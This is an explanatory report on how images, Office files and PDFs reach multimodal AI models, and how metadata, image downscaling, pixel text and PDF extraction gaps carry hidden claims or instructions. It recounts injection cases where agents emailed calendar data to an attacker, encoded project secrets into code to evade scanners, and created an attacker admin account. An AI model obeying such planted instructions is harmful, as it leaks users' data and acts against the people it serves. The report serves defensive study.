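# File metadata, polyglot files and format confusion as attack vectors on multimodal AI agents

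## How a file becomes the text and images a model reads

Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini accept uploaded files. AI agents, in which a model plans steps and runs software tools on someone's behalf, also fetch files on their own from inboxes, shared drives and websites. The model receives documents and photos as text and images, though some models, including Gemini, also accept audio and video. Other software converts each file into a form the model accepts, and what it extracts does not always match what a person sees on the screen.

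Most files contain more than they display. A photo file includes the camera's settings and often where the photo was taken. An office document includes its author's name, descriptions of its pictures and sometimes text that someone hid and forgot. Anyone who can send a file can write into these parts, so security researchers have begun to study which of them reach a model and what happens when they do. They also study files that two programs interpret differently. The extreme case is the polyglot file, a single file that is valid in two or more formats.

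This section uses two ordinary files as examples. One is a holiday photo that a phone saved as a JPEG. The other is a Microsoft Word report, saved as a .docx file, with a footer on each page and the photo pasted in on page two.

### What a file contains

A file is a sequence of bytes, and a file format is a convention for interpreting them. Most of the bytes in the holiday photo, a JPEG, encode its pixels in compressed form. The format also allows metadata before the pixel data. Metadata is data about the content, such as its title, author, camera and description. Cameras and editing programs write much of it in a standard set of fields called EXIF. A photo viewer displays the pixels and shows the EXIF fields only if the user asks for them.

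The Word report is a .docx file, which is a ZIP archive, a bundle of compressed files. Most of these files are XML, which is text with tags around it. The main text is in a part named document.xml, and the docProps folder holds metadata such as the author's name and when the document was last printed, according to Forensics Wiki. Headers, footers, footnotes and comments are stored in separate parts, and other files record how the parts fit together. The pasted photo may also have alt text, a written description for people who cannot see it. Other document formats, including EPUB for e-books, also use a ZIP package, according to the Library of Congress's catalogue of formats.

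Some formats can also hold code. Web pages routinely contain scripts, PDF files can contain them too, and Word has a macro-enabled format for documents that include small programs. JPEG has no place for a script that a photo viewer would run.

### How software recognises a format

Before a program can read a file, it has to determine the file's format, and it can use three clues. The first and most familiar is the file name's extension, such as .jpg or .docx. The second is the declared type, or MIME type, a label such as "image/jpeg" that a web server or an uploading program attaches to the file. The third is the signature bytes, which are part of the file itself, usually its first few bytes, and have a fixed value for each format.

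*MIME Sniffing*, the web standard for identifying file types, published by the browser makers' standards body WHATWG, lists the common signatures. A JPEG starts with the hexadecimal bytes FF D8 FF, a PDF with the characters "%PDF-", and a ZIP archive with "PK" and two further bytes. The Word report also starts with "PK" because it is a ZIP archive. That signature doesn't show what the archive contains, so a program must look inside to tell a Word document from an e-book or a folder of photos.

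The clues can contradict one another. Many web servers declare a type that does not match what they send, so browsers began examining the content. Each browser maker wrote its own rules for this, and the differences created a security problem. A website might accept a stranger's upload as a harmless image, while a visitor's browser treated the same bytes as a web page and ran the script inside. The standard exists largely to prevent this. It also tells browsers to ignore the extension of anything fetched over the web, because extensions are "unreliable and easily spoofed". Format confusion occurs when two programs treat one file as different formats or interpret the same format differently. AI products have the same problem because they also pass a file through several programs before anything reaches the model.

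### Three ingestion paths

The model context is everything a model is given to read in one request: the developer's instructions, the user's question, the conversation so far and any content that software has extracted from files. The ingestion path is the chain of software that carries a file's content into that context. There are three basic kinds of ingestion path, and products mix them.

On the image path, the model receives a picture. When someone uploads a photo to a chat, for example, the service decodes the pixels, shrinks the picture if it is too large and hands it to the model in small square patches. According to Anthropic's developer documentation, its recent models work on patches of 28 by 28 pixels, and a picture of 3,840 by 2,160 pixels shrinks to 2,576 by 1,449. The model does not receive the EXIF fields. Claude gets no metadata from images passed to it, according to Anthropic's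 *Vision*, and OpenAI states that its models process neither the metadata nor the original file name. A document can also take the image path if a renderer, a program that draws a file as a person sees it, first turns its pages into pictures.

On the text path, which the Word report normally takes, a program called an extractor pulls the text out of a file without displaying it. OpenAI's programming interface extracts only text from .docx files, according to *File inputs*, and the Claude app does the same, according to Anthropic's *Upload files to Claude*. Neither passes on pictures embedded in a Word file, so the model doesn't receive the holiday photo on page two of the report. Google's *Document understanding* warns developers that Gemini treats anything other than a PDF as plain text, losing charts and formatting. Cost explains much of this. *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models*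 (Li, 2026) estimates that extracting a document's text costs roughly a hundredth as much as drawing its pages and having a model look at them.

PDFs usually reach a model as both page images and extracted text. OpenAI and Google send both, and Anthropic's *PDF support* describes the same arrangement for Claude. A model that receives the page images is therefore still exposed to whatever the extractor found. The mix can also change with the file. The Claude app analyses both text and visual elements in PDFs of up to 100 pages, but only text in longer ones, up to the 1,000-page limit. If the Word report were a PDF and an appendix took it past 100 pages, the app would process its text but not the holiday photo.

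On the tool path, the agent chooses how to open the file. The model writes a short program or calls an existing one, and whatever the program prints goes into the model's context. Spreadsheets often take this path. OpenAI states that ChatGPT Enterprise always opens them with Code Interpreter, a tool in which the model writes and runs Python, and the Claude app accepts .xlsx files only if the user has switched on code execution. Coding agents, which work directly on a programmer's files, routinely handle documents this way. One agent may run a standard extractor on the Word report, while another may unzip it and read the XML, where the author's name and the alt text are visible.

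Because agents can also read files with tools, it is hard to say in general what a model receives. An agent asked when the holiday photo was taken could reasonably run a program that prints the EXIF fields. The model would then read every printed field, including a free-text description that a stranger may have written. If the same photo were uploaded to the same model as an image, the model would receive none of these fields. In tests on Office documents, Li found that the path mattered more than the model. Claude and Gemini as chat assistants were far easier to mislead than the coding agents from the same two companies.

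The companies' statements cover only what their own software does with a file. A business that builds a photo archive on one of these models may use its own code to read the caption field and paste it into the request as text. The model provider's promise about image metadata does not apply to that text.

### What an extractor decides

One can judge an extractor by comparing its output with the human view, which is what a person sees when the file is open in its usual program with default settings. For Li, that means a Word document in print layout, an Excel workbook in its ordinary grid of cells and a PowerPoint file running as a slide show, with hidden text left hidden. The human view depends on the program, since Microsoft Office and LibreOffice may display the same file differently. Any difference between the human view and the text an extractor passes on is an extraction divergence.

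Li traces such differences to three decisions that every extractor embodies, whether or not its programmers thought of them as decisions.

- **Selection** settles what to include. In the Word report an extractor may read only document.xml and lose the footer, which every human reader sees. It may equally pick up alt text or a passage that the author marked as hidden, which no human reader sees in the default view.
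- **Interpretation** settles whether to apply the display rules that turn a stored value into a visible one. Suppose the report's budget comes from a spreadsheet. Li gives the example of a cell that stores 1,000,000 and, through a common Excel setting for showing figures in thousands, displays $1,000. Many extractors pass on the million.
- **Serialization** settles the order. A page has two dimensions and a string of text has one, so an extractor must put columns, boxes and captions into some sequence. Li describes a sentence in a Word document with a small floating text box in the middle that negates it. One widely used extractor leaves the box out. Another puts its text after the paragraph, where it no longer negates anything.

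Very little of this is faulty software in the usual sense. Programmers wrote many extractors for search, indexing or data analysis, where users want the stored value and alt text is useful. *What Users See Is Not What Models Read* (Liu and Ming, 2026) explains that PDF also keeps separate information for drawing a character and for copying it as text, which helps search and screen readers, and that its standard does not require the two to agree. This becomes a problem when a person approves a document based on one version and a model acts on the other. The person is unlikely to notice, because applications do not ordinarily show users the extracted text.

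Liu and Ming also propose a test for when a divergence is serious, which compares the claims a person can see in a document with the claims in the extracted text. A claim is material if adding, removing or contradicting it changes the answer to the task at hand. The extraction is sound if it contains no material claim that is absent from the visible page or contradicts it, and complete if it omits no visible material claim. A stray page number in the middle of a sentence is therefore not serious, but a missing footer can be if it states the maximum safe pressure of a pump.

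### Three kinds of harm

The best-known danger is indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker places instructions in content that a model reads while working for someone else. The content may be a web page, an email or a document, and the user who asks for a summary doesn't know the instructions are there. In ordinary prompt injection, the person typing to the model supplies the hostile instructions. *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* (Breitinger, Gruber and colleagues, 2026) credits the idea of indirect injection to Greshake and colleagues, who described it in 2023. The attack works because a language model receives both its instructions and the content it reads as text, and may confuse the two.

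The damage an injected instruction can do depends on the model's permissions. Breitinger and colleagues tested an AI system that helps investigators examine seized devices. Using only text planted on the device, they got it to change a reported conclusion, write a file of the attacker's choosing to the investigator's computer and cause outgoing network traffic. If the model had lacked permission to write files or reach the network, only the changed conclusion would have been possible.

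A file can also mislead a model without giving it instructions. If a hidden passage in the Word report states that the supplier holds a security certificate, a model asked about the supplier may repeat the claim as fact. An extractor can also mislead the model by dropping a sentence that states an exception. Filters that look for hostile instructions miss these cases because there are none to find. In October 2026, Li tested five documents of this sort on eight chat assistants and coding agents, and each product was misled by at least one.

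Planted text does not always change a model's output, however. Breitinger and colleagues cite an experiment by Thornton (2026) in which planting comments that code had already been audited made no significant difference to the verdicts of eight code-reviewing models. A plausible reason is that the models had the code itself to check. A model asked for the total in a budget, by contrast, often has only the figure that the extractor supplied.

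The remaining danger is in the parsing software, which decodes a file's structure. A malformed file may crash it, exhaust the computer's memory or, at worst, let the attacker run a program on the machine. The holiday photo could in principle do this to an image library before any model received the image. Both Li and Breitinger and colleagues rightly treat such attacks as separate from their own subject, because the remedy is different. Fixing a vulnerable image library requires a patch rather than a better-trained model, and that patch offers no protection against a false sentence in a footnote.

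For any file type, though, hidden instructions and false facts can affect the model only if some step copies the field containing them into model context. If no step does, the attack fails on that path. Even when the field is copied, the model may still ignore the instruction or doubt the claim. The location in the holiday photo's EXIF fields doesn't reach the model when someone uploads the photo to Claude as an image, but it does when an agent prints the fields with a tool. The author's name in the Word report reaches the model only if the extractor reads docProps or an agent looks there.

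## Image files: metadata, resizing and frames

Besides its pixels and location, the holiday photo's file may contain captions, keywords, names and an editing history, stored in several overlapping sets of fields. The software that passes the file to the model determines which of these fields the model reads. A service may also shrink, flatten or rotate the picture before the model receives it, so the model's picture can differ from the one on the user's screen.

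### What the metadata fields hold

EXIF mainly holds data the camera records, such as the time of the exposure, the lens settings, the phone model and often the GPS coordinates. It also has free-text fields, including a description, the photographer's name and a comment. In a JPEG, the EXIF block can take up about 64 kilobytes, enough for some ten thousand words.

The International Press Telecommunications Council defined the IPTC fields so that picture agencies could send a headline, caption, credit line and keywords along with a photo. XMP, a later format from Adobe, stores properties as XML and can hold almost anything, including copies of EXIF and IPTC values and a log of edits. PNG, the usual format for screenshots and diagrams, has its own text fields. Each pairs a keyword, such as Title, Author, Description or Comment, with a string of text.

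One photo can therefore contain several captions that don't match. Cameras, editing programs and publishing systems often write overlapping fields, and software that reads them should not assume that they agree, according to *What is Image Metadata?*, a glossary entry from the media-processing company Transloadit. Photo libraries may also keep metadata outside the image, in a separate "sidecar" file or a database, and deleting the fields from the image leaves those copies in place.

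Anyone with a copy of a photo can change all of these fields using free software. A program that reads an ordinary caption has no way to check whether the photographer, a picture editor or a stranger wrote it. Many social networks strip most metadata from the photos they publish, but email and shared drives, where agents get many of their files, usually deliver files unchanged.

### Photos sent to a model as images

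Anthropic and OpenAI both say that their models receive no metadata with an image, but neither presents this as a security feature. Anthropic mentions it in answer to a common question, and OpenAI lists it among its models' limitations, alongside trouble with chess positions and fisheye photos. Both statements are probably meant for developers who want to ask when a photo was taken. They are still clear, and they fit how these models work, because a model receives an image as small squares of the picture, which don't include a caption field.

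Google's guide for developers who send pictures to Gemini, *Image understanding*, contains no comparable statement. It covers file formats, the number of images in a request, token counts and rotation, but not EXIF or other metadata. Gemini also processes large pictures as tiles of 768 by 768 pixels, so metadata probably doesn't reach it by this path either. This is an inference from the design, and a developer who depends on it should test it or remove the metadata first.

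The companies also accept different formats. Google accepts HEIC, the default format for iPhone photos, and Google Cloud's *Image understanding* lists it too. Anthropic and OpenAI list only JPEG, PNG, WebP and GIF for their programming interfaces. A HEIC photo must therefore be converted before it is sent to either company's interface, and the converter may keep, drop or rewrite the metadata. This makes no difference to a model that receives only the pixels, but it affects the copy that the app stores, which another program may later read as text.

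### Metadata that arrives as text

The same photo can reach the same model as text if it is first converted with MarkItDown, a free Microsoft program that turns files into Markdown, a simple text format that language models handle well. For a JPEG or PNG, MarkItDown uses ExifTool, a separate program that reads metadata, if it is available. It then copies up to ten fields into its output. Four are the image's size, GPS position and two dates. The other six are the title, caption, description, keywords, artist and author, which are free text, so anyone can write anything in them. MarkItDown doesn't copy the camera's model or settings. ExifTool also reads PNG text fields, so a screenshot's title or description should come through too.

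Each field appears in the output as a line with a name and a value, and nothing marks the value as text written by a stranger. MarkItDown does not extract text from the picture itself, so in its basic setup it outputs only metadata for the holiday photo. A person who opens the file sees a beach, while the model receives a caption, a name and a pair of coordinates. The two share no content except what the caption gets right, so the extraction divergence is about as wide as it can be.

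A developer can narrow the gap by connecting a vision model to MarkItDown. MarkItDown then sends the photo to the model, asks for a detailed caption, and adds it below the metadata under the heading "Description". If the metadata also includes a description, the output contains two, one from whoever filled in the metadata field and one from the vision model. A model that later reads this output can tell them apart only by their layout.

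MarkItDown passes on image metadata only if ExifTool is installed, so two companies running the same version of MarkItDown can expose their models to different content. An administrator could enable metadata extraction unintentionally by installing ExifTool for another purpose. MarkItDown rejects ExifTool versions before 12.24 because of a flaw that became public in 2021.

Retrieval frameworks, which divide a company's documents into passages and search them for a model, can also pass metadata to the model. They may store a file's name, path and dates with each passage, and the developer's settings determine which of these go into the prompt. A file name can reach a model this way, even though OpenAI's models never get the original name of a photo that arrives as an image. If an agent runs ExifTool itself, the metadata it sees depends less on such settings, because ExifTool normally prints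 every field it recognises, many more than MarkItDown's ten.

In their paper on AI-assisted forensics, Breitinger and colleagues consider each place where an attacker might put something and rate whether a program, a human examiner and a model would notice it. An item is "hidden" from a reader who processes it but cannot judge it from that alone, and "unreachable" for a reader who cannot examine it at all. They rate an EXIF field as visible to forensic tools and hidden from an examiner who looks at the photo in the usual way. They give it two ratings for the model, visible if the pipeline extracts EXIF as text and unreachable if the pipeline passes on only image data.

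Breitinger and colleagues describe a hypothetical EXIF attack that contains no instruction. A suspect changes a photo's GPS coordinates so that they contradict the scene. The coordinates look ordinary on their own, and a routine review does not compare them with the picture. A model that receives both could compare them, and the deception works if the model resolves the contradiction without mentioning it. The three attacks that the researchers carried out used plain text files.

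One of those attacks shows what can happen when photos reach a model only as text. The seized disk contained two photographs of rhinoceroses and a note claiming that the animals were triceratopses. When the examiner asked whether any pictures were classified as rhinos, the model answered that there were none. It had an earlier label of "rhinoceros" for both files but discarded it because of the note. The model, Gemma 4 12B, can process images, but its connection to the forensic program Autopsy returned every file as text, so it could not see the photos. This was a single run. The answer mentioned the note, so an attentive examiner could have caught the mistake.

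### Orientation, transparency and animation

A few metadata fields affect how a picture is displayed. Phones often save the pixels as the sensor recorded them and add an EXIF orientation value, which specifies how to rotate or mirror the photo for display. If a program drops the metadata without first rotating the pixels, the model gets a sideways photo while the person sees an upright one. Transloadit points out that a program that rotates the pixels must also reset the orientation value, or the next program will rotate them again.

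Anthropic warns that Claude may make mistakes with rotated images, and OpenAI warns that its models may misinterpret rotated or upside-down text. Google advises developers to check an image's rotation before sending it. None of the three companies explains in these guides whether its service applies the orientation value. The probable harm is an ordinary error, such as a wrong total from a sideways receipt.

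PNG, WebP and GIF images can also have transparent areas, and what appears behind them depends on the program. Black text on a transparent background is easy to read in a viewer with a white page but disappears in one with a black page. A service that prepares the image for a model may fill the transparent areas with a colour or discard the transparency information, so the model may receive an image that differs from the one on the user's screen. The three guides do not cover this. Developers who send logos or diagrams can avoid the uncertainty by filling in the background themselves.

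The rules for animations are public. Claude uses only the first frame, OpenAI accepts GIFs only if they are not animated, and Google's list of image formats for Gemini omits GIF. If someone sends Claude an animated chart whose bars grow until the final figures appear, the person sees the figures but Claude receives only empty axes. This input is incomplete by Liu and Ming's test because it lacks a visible claim that matters to the task.

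### Pictures that change when they shrink

*Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems*, published by the security company Trail of Bits in August 2025, describes attacks on working products. The attacks use images that look harmless at full size but show instructions once a service shrinks them. Earlier researchers used the same weakness against older vision systems, which required images of a fixed size. Newer models are more flexible about size, but the software around them may still shrink large images.

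A program shrinks a picture by computing each new pixel from one or more old ones, which can turn fine detail into a different pattern. On television, for example, the narrow stripes of a shirt can become broad wavy bands. The Nyquist–Shannon sampling theorem explains this effect. If a pattern changes too quickly for the spacing of the samples, the samples no longer determine what the pattern was, and the copy can show a coarser pattern that wasn't in the original. Trail of Bits prepared pictures in which the coarser pattern that appears after shrinking is text.

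The attack depends on the exact software because image libraries implement even the standard resizing methods differently. Trail of Bits therefore had to identify each product's method first. That takes skill and patience, but an attacker would need to do it only once per product, at least until the company changes its software.

The most serious result Trail of Bits describes involved Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent. The researchers connected it to Zapier, a service that links apps such as calendars and email. A user uploaded an ordinary-looking picture, and resizing it made hidden instructions appear. The model followed them and sent the user's Google Calendar data to an attacker's email address. Gemini CLI did not ask for permission because the default configuration for the Zapier connection approved every action in advance. A confirmation step would have given the user a chance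 to stop the email.

The images also worked on Gemini's website and API, Google's developer site Vertex AI Studio, Google Assistant on an Android phone, and Genspark, another company's agent. In Vertex AI Studio, the user saw the full-size picture while the model worked from the small one. Gemini CLI showed no preview. Trail of Bits published no replies from Google or Genspark. It advised developers to limit the size of uploads instead of shrinking them or, if they must shrink them, to show the user the version the model gets. Its more important recommendation was that text in an image should never trigger a sensitive action without the user's explicit consent.

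Some services now shrink images less. By default, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra keeps an image's original dimensions unless one side is longer than 65,535 pixels, though OpenAI rejects images that need more than 30,000 patches of 32 by 32 pixels. A phone photo of 4,032 by 3,024 pixels, a common size, needs 11,970 patches, so it would arrive at full size. The older GPT-5.4 would by default receive it at a width of about 1,800 pixels. Developers can still choose a "low" setting, which shrinks images for GPT-6 Astra to fit within 512 by 512 pixels.

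Anthropic still shrinks large images. Under its published limits, its recent models would receive the holiday photo at about 2,200 pixels wide, with less than a third of its original pixel count. Developers can now have Anthropic reject an oversized image with an error instead. Anthropic automatically rejects oversized screenshots that an agent takes while operating a computer or browser.

Neither company presents these rules as a response to Trail of Bits. They mention fine detail and accurate coordinates, since an agent needs to know where a button is to click it. The rules still help against scaling attacks, because those attacks require a resizing step. Google's products made up most of Trail of Bits' list. Google now lets developers set the maximum number of tokens for each image, but its guide describes neither a way to reject large images nor a preview, so it is uncertain whether scaling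 attacks would still work on Gemini.

Cost is another reason resizing persists. Anthropic charges about $19 to process a thousand images of 3,840 by 2,160 pixels with Claude Opus 5.5, and about $5 for a thousand images of 1,000 by 1,000. It advises developers who don't need the detail to shrink images before uploading them. The resizing then happens in the developer's own software, where Anthropic's rules don't apply and the user may again see only the original.

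Shrinking an image can also remove information. Anthropic warns that both shrinking and heavy JPEG compression can make text less legible. The model may receive a photographed contract with unreadable small print, even though a person could read it by zooming in on the original.

### Instructions in the picture itself

In July 2026, researchers disclosed two attacks that needed no resizing. Sudipta Chattopadhyay and Murali Ediga of the ASSET Research Group at the University of Missouri-Kansas City disclosed one of them, Ghostcommit, on 11 July, according to NSFOCUS's *AI Security Incident Case*. The attacker proposes adding a harmless-looking page of project rules for coding agents to a software project. The page refers the agents to a PNG image, which contains an instruction to copy the project's passwords and access keys. The attack relies on code reviewers rarely opening images.

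Antipov (2026) reports in *Загрузил PNG с котиком, потерял все пароли проекта* that two automatic code reviewers, CodeRabbit and Bugbot, did not flag the attack. CodeRabbit skips images by default, and it gave no warning even when the researchers openly labelled the instruction as an attack. The attack begins when a developer asks an agent for routine code. The agent reads the project's rules, opens the image and writes the secrets into the new code, encoded so that leak scanners do not recognise them. In one trial, which used Claude Sonnet in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, the decoded text matched the secret file exactly. If the developer then publishes the code, the attacker can recover the secrets from it.

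The results depended on the coding tool. Antipov reports that Cursor and Google's Antigravity leaked the secrets with Sonnet, Gemini and GPT-5.5. Anthropic's Claude Code refused with every model the researchers tested, including Sonnet, according to Malwarebytes' *Ghostcommit attack hides malicious AI instructions in images* (2026). In one case Claude Opus wrote out the secrets, then recognised the trick and deleted them. Malwarebytes attributes the differences to the tool, which decides which files to load, which project rules to trust and which safeguards to apply. In Li's tests on Office documents, the software around the model also mattered more than the model.

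Careful human review would have exposed the picture, but many projects skip it. Chattopadhyay and Ediga examined 6,480 proposed changes to 300 of the most active public projects over 90 days. NSFOCUS reports that 73% of the accepted changes had received no substantive review from a person or a program. The researchers also built a checker that examines images along with code. In a test on 80 new proposals, it caught every attack that used a picture, missed one other attack and raised no false alarms on 30 harmless changes, according to Antipov. These results are good, but the same team designed both the attack and the checker, so an outside test would be more convincing.

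With InkJect, which the AI security company DeepKeep announced the same month, a person could open the picture and still miss the text. Antipov (2026) describes two versions in *Пустая на вид картинка — полноценная команда для ИИ*. In one, the words were white or nearly white on a white background, so the image looked blank. In the other, optical character recognition (OCR), which some filters use to find text in pictures, did not detect the words. The models read the words in both cases.

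DeepKeep tested GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.5, and all four carried out the hidden instructions in both versions. In its scenario, a user asks an agent to set up a website from a public code repository, and one of the project's images contains the hidden instructions. The agent sets up a working website but also creates an administrator account for the attacker. DeepKeep says the models would have refused the same commands as ordinary text. In the announcement carried by IT-Online, it attributes the problem to safeguards that block injected text but do not extend to images. DeepKeep also says it told OpenAI and Anthropic beforehand.

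Antipov doesn't report the number of attempts, so the attack can work on these models, but how often is unknown. Both companies have since released newer models. The finding about filters is less likely to become outdated. A filter that runs OCR on an image and checks the text can miss words that the model reads, and it may miss more as models get better at reading poor images.

In both attacks, as in Trail of Bits' study, the text was in the pixels. Deleting every EXIF, XMP, IPTC and PNG text field from those images would not have stopped either attack, and the companies' statements about metadata don't apply to them. Breitinger and colleagues use the same method to rate text in pixels as they use for EXIF. An examiner and a vision model can both see ordinary text in a picture, but forensic tools without OCR can't read it. The model can also read low-contrast text that the examiner can't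 see. The researchers also consider pixel changes that are too small for a person to notice but make a model misclassify a picture. Making these changes requires knowledge of the model's internals that a typical suspect lacks.

Which parts of an image file reach the model depends on the path the file takes. The MarkItDown column applies when ExifTool is available and no vision model writes captions.

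| Part of the file | Sent as an image | Converted by MarkItDown | Opened by an agent with a command line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title, caption, description, keywords, author | Not to Claude or OpenAI's models; Google does not state it for Gemini | Yes | If the agent prints the metadata |
| Date taken and GPS position | Not to Claude or OpenAI's models; Google does not state it for Gemini | Yes | If the agent prints the metadata |
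| Camera model and settings | Not to Claude or OpenAI's models; Google does not state it for Gemini | No | If the agent prints the metadata |
| PNG text fields | Not to Claude or OpenAI's models; Google does not state it for Gemini | Probably, for fields such as title, author and description | If the agent prints the metadata |
| EXIF orientation | Not as text, but the picture may arrive sideways | No | If the agent prints the metadata |
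| File name | Not to OpenAI's models; the other two guides do not mention it | No | Yes, when the agent lists or opens the file |
| Text in the pixels, including faint text | Yes, if it is still legible after any resizing | No | If the agent views the picture or runs OCR |
| Frames after the first | Not to Claude; OpenAI does not accept animated GIFs, and Google does not list GIF | No | If the agent extracts them |

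## PDF files: the page a person sees and the text a model receives

If someone exports the Word report as a PDF and uploads it to a chat assistant, the model often receives each page twice, as a picture and as extracted text. The picture should match what a person sees, but the text may not, because the extractor works from other information in the file.

### How a PDF draws text and how software recovers it

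A PDF page is mostly a list of drawing commands. To put the word "Total" on the page, the file specifies a font, a position and a code for each character. Each code selects a shape, called a glyph, from the font. The renderer can paint the five glyphs without any information about which letters they represent. The program that made the PDF may have numbered the glyphs in any order.

An extractor needs the letters, so it translates the codes into Unicode, the standard numbering of characters that most software uses for text. According to Liu and Ming, extractors first look in the font's ToUnicode table, which gives the letter or letters for each code. If the table is missing, they use the names of the glyphs, such as "A" or "comma". If the names are missing too, they treat the code itself as a Unicode number. Developers handle missing or ambiguous information differently, so two extractors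 can return different text from the same page.

A PDF can also use an attribute called ActualText to attach replacement text to a passage. Renderers ignore this text, but some extractors return it in place of the text on the page.

Both features have ordinary uses. Many fonts draw the letters "fi" as one joined glyph, and a search for "file" works only if the table translates that glyph into two letters. When a word breaks across two lines, replacement text can supply the whole word to a screen reader or to someone who copies it. These uses require that the text be able to differ from the glyphs, and the PDF standard, ISO 32000, does not require the text and the glyphs to mean the same thing.

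Liu and Ming don't consider this a defect in the standard, which predates the practice of giving PDFs to language models. But the risk isn't entirely new. They cite Markwood and colleagues, who showed in 2017 that a PDF could display one text to readers and supply another to online services.

### Four families of gap

Liu and Ming searched for such disagreements systematically, starting from a machine-readable version of the PDF standard. They used a language model to identify places where programs might interpret a file differently, then tested these on open-source PDF software. Of 532 groups of test files, 154 produced different pictures or text in different programs, and 72 of those produced different text. After merging groups that had the same cause and checking that the visible page stayed stable, the researchers had 25 "extraction gaps", 14 of which had no close counterpart in earlier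 work on PDFs and language models. They sort the gaps into four families.

Three gaps involve replaced text. In one of the paper's illustrations, the page shows the word "SAFE" but the extractor returns "FRAUD". The file specifies different text for the visible word and contains no hidden passage.

Eleven gaps involve hidden text, which the extractor returns although the page doesn't show it. The text may be white on a white page, fully transparent, too small to read, outside the page or on a layer that is switched off. In the exported report, a person might see an empty margin where the model receives an extra paragraph about the supplier. Li notes that some job applicants already hide such text in their résumés for AI screening software.

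Text extraction can also change the reading order, even when every word is visible on the page and extracted correctly. Suppose the report has a table with three products on the left and their prices on the right. A person reads across each row, but an extractor that follows the order of the drawing commands may return the three products and then the three prices. The model then has to infer which price belongs to which product.

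The remaining eight gaps involve font decoding. The font lacks information the extractor needs, so the extractor guesses. In one test, the page shows "ABC" and some extractors return "CAB". In others, plain English on the page comes out as Chinese characters. Fonts with missing information are also common in legitimate files. Liu and Ming found them in about 7% of 4,722 academic papers, mainly because of LaTeX typesetting tools.

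A filter that searches for hidden text can help only with the hidden-text family, because the other three families contain no hidden passage.

### Results from 16 programs and seven services

Liu and Ming first tested the PDF software without any language model. They made a one-page PDF for each of the 25 gaps and ran them all through 16 programs. Ten of the programs can both draw a page and extract its text, so Liu and Ming compared the text each one extracted with the page it drew. This way, a mismatch couldn't result from choosing an unusually strict viewer as the reference.

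None of the ten was consistent on every file. Adobe Acrobat had the fewest mismatches, with 9 of 25, and PDFium, the open-source engine in Google Chrome, had the most, with 22. Acrobat's result looks slightly better than it is because Acrobat failed to export any usable text from several of the font-decoding files, and the researchers did not count those failures as mismatches.

The other six programs produce text for retrieval systems and similar products. They exposed between 10 gaps (LlamaParse) and 20 (PyPDF). All six used the font's ToUnicode table when it contradicted the page. None returned ActualText, an accessibility feature that supplies replacement text, so false replacement text did not affect them. A developer who added support for ActualText could remove that protection.

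In March 2026 the researchers tested seven commercial services through their official APIs, using one-page documents and two ordinary requests. One was for a short summary of a news article, and the attack succeeded if the summary repeated a claim found only in the extracted text. The other was for a short answer, such as a review code, and the attack succeeded if the model gave the version in the extracted text. The planted text contained harmless claims and answers but no instructions to the model.

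Every service exposed at least 12 of the 25 gaps, and GPT-5.4 exposed 21. Liu and Ming also tested the companies' web chat products by hand and got quite different results.

| Service | Gaps exposed through the API | Gaps exposed in web chat |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 21 | 19 |
| Grok 4.2 | 17 | 18 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 17 | 14 |
| Qwen (Qwen-Long in the API, Qwen 3.5 in web chat) | 17 | 13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 15 | 19 |
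| GLM-5.1 | 14 | 14 |
| Gemini 3 | 12 | 0 for one-page files |

A gap counted as exposed if an attack through it worked at least once in ten API calls. Requiring eight successes instead of one would have changed the results little. The summary attack worked at least once in 69 pairings of a gap and a service, and at least eight times in 65 of them. The short-answer attack worked at least once in 100 pairings, and at least eight times in 96 of them.

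The researchers also ran 1,260 control tests across the seven services, removing the gap from each document but leaving the visible page and the request unchanged. The planted claim or answer never appeared, so the models had not invented the claims or inferred them from the visible text. The researchers also read every successful summary and did not count those that only warned the user about hidden text.

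The totals are a poor way to rank the services by danger, because an attacker needs only one gap that works. Gemini's API had the lowest total but exposed ten of the eleven hidden-text gaps. The documents were also short and artificial, and a false sentence may affect the summary of a long contract less than that of a one-page story.

Sending page images along with the extracted text did not protect the models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all do this, yet their APIs still exposed many gaps. This is understandable with hidden text, because the image lacks the extra paragraph but doesn't contradict it. With replaced text, the image does contradict the extracted words, and the models often reported the extracted version anyway.

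The companies have good reasons to include the text. It can spare a model from deciphering small print, and Google does not charge for the text it extracts from PDFs for Gemini 3. Google's cloud documentation recommends PDFs with real text over scans, particularly for contracts. OpenAI lets developers choose a low level of detail for the page images, which saves tokens but probably makes the images less useful for checking the text.

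### The ingestion path matters more than the model

In Liu and Ming's tests, Anthropic's Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 all exposed the same 15 gaps, although they range from a small, cheap model to a large, capable one. If a more capable model could recognise the false text, Opus should have done better than Haiku. The results probably match because all three models receive their text from the same software.

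GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4 each exposed 21 gaps, and GPT-5.5 exposed 18. The three that disappeared all involved text that was invisible because of its size or position. GPT-5.4 exposed only 17 gaps when the researchers used Microsoft's Azure cloud instead of OpenAI's own API. The same three gaps disappeared, along with one reading-order gap. Both changes look like the effect of a filter that removes text with an impossible size or position, rather than better judgement by the model. Sonnet 4.6 exposed 15 gaps whether accessed through Amazon's Bedrock cloud or Anthropic's API.

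A developer can change what a model receives from a PDF without intending to. According to Anthropic, Claude receives only the extracted text of a PDF through Bedrock's Converse interface unless the developer turns on citations. A three-page PDF uses about 1,000 tokens as text alone, compared with about 7,000 when Claude also receives the pages as images. A developer who leaves citations off to keep answers tidy also prevents the model from seeing the pages. OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many companies' models, uses a model's own PDF processing if it has any and otherwise sends the file to an OCR engine by default, so switching models can also change how the PDF is processed.

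Running a model on one's own computer doesn't avoid the problem. Liu and Ming tested two popular applications for doing this and found that Ollama's built-in extractor passed on false or hidden text for 16 gaps, and LM Studio's for 17. In these tests they checked only whether the text entered the model's context, and did not score the answers.

Gemini's web chat is the clearest case of a product that changes how it processes PDFs without telling the user. With PDFs of 1, 40 and 80 pages, it exposed none of the 25 gaps, as one would expect if the model received only pictures of the pages. At 120 pages, with the test page at the end, it exposed 21 gaps, more than Gemini's API did with a one-page PDF. Liu and Ming suspect that Google switches to text extraction to save money on long documents, and Li's cost estimate makes this plausible. The Claude app also drops visual analysis for long PDFs,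 but Anthropic publishes the threshold.

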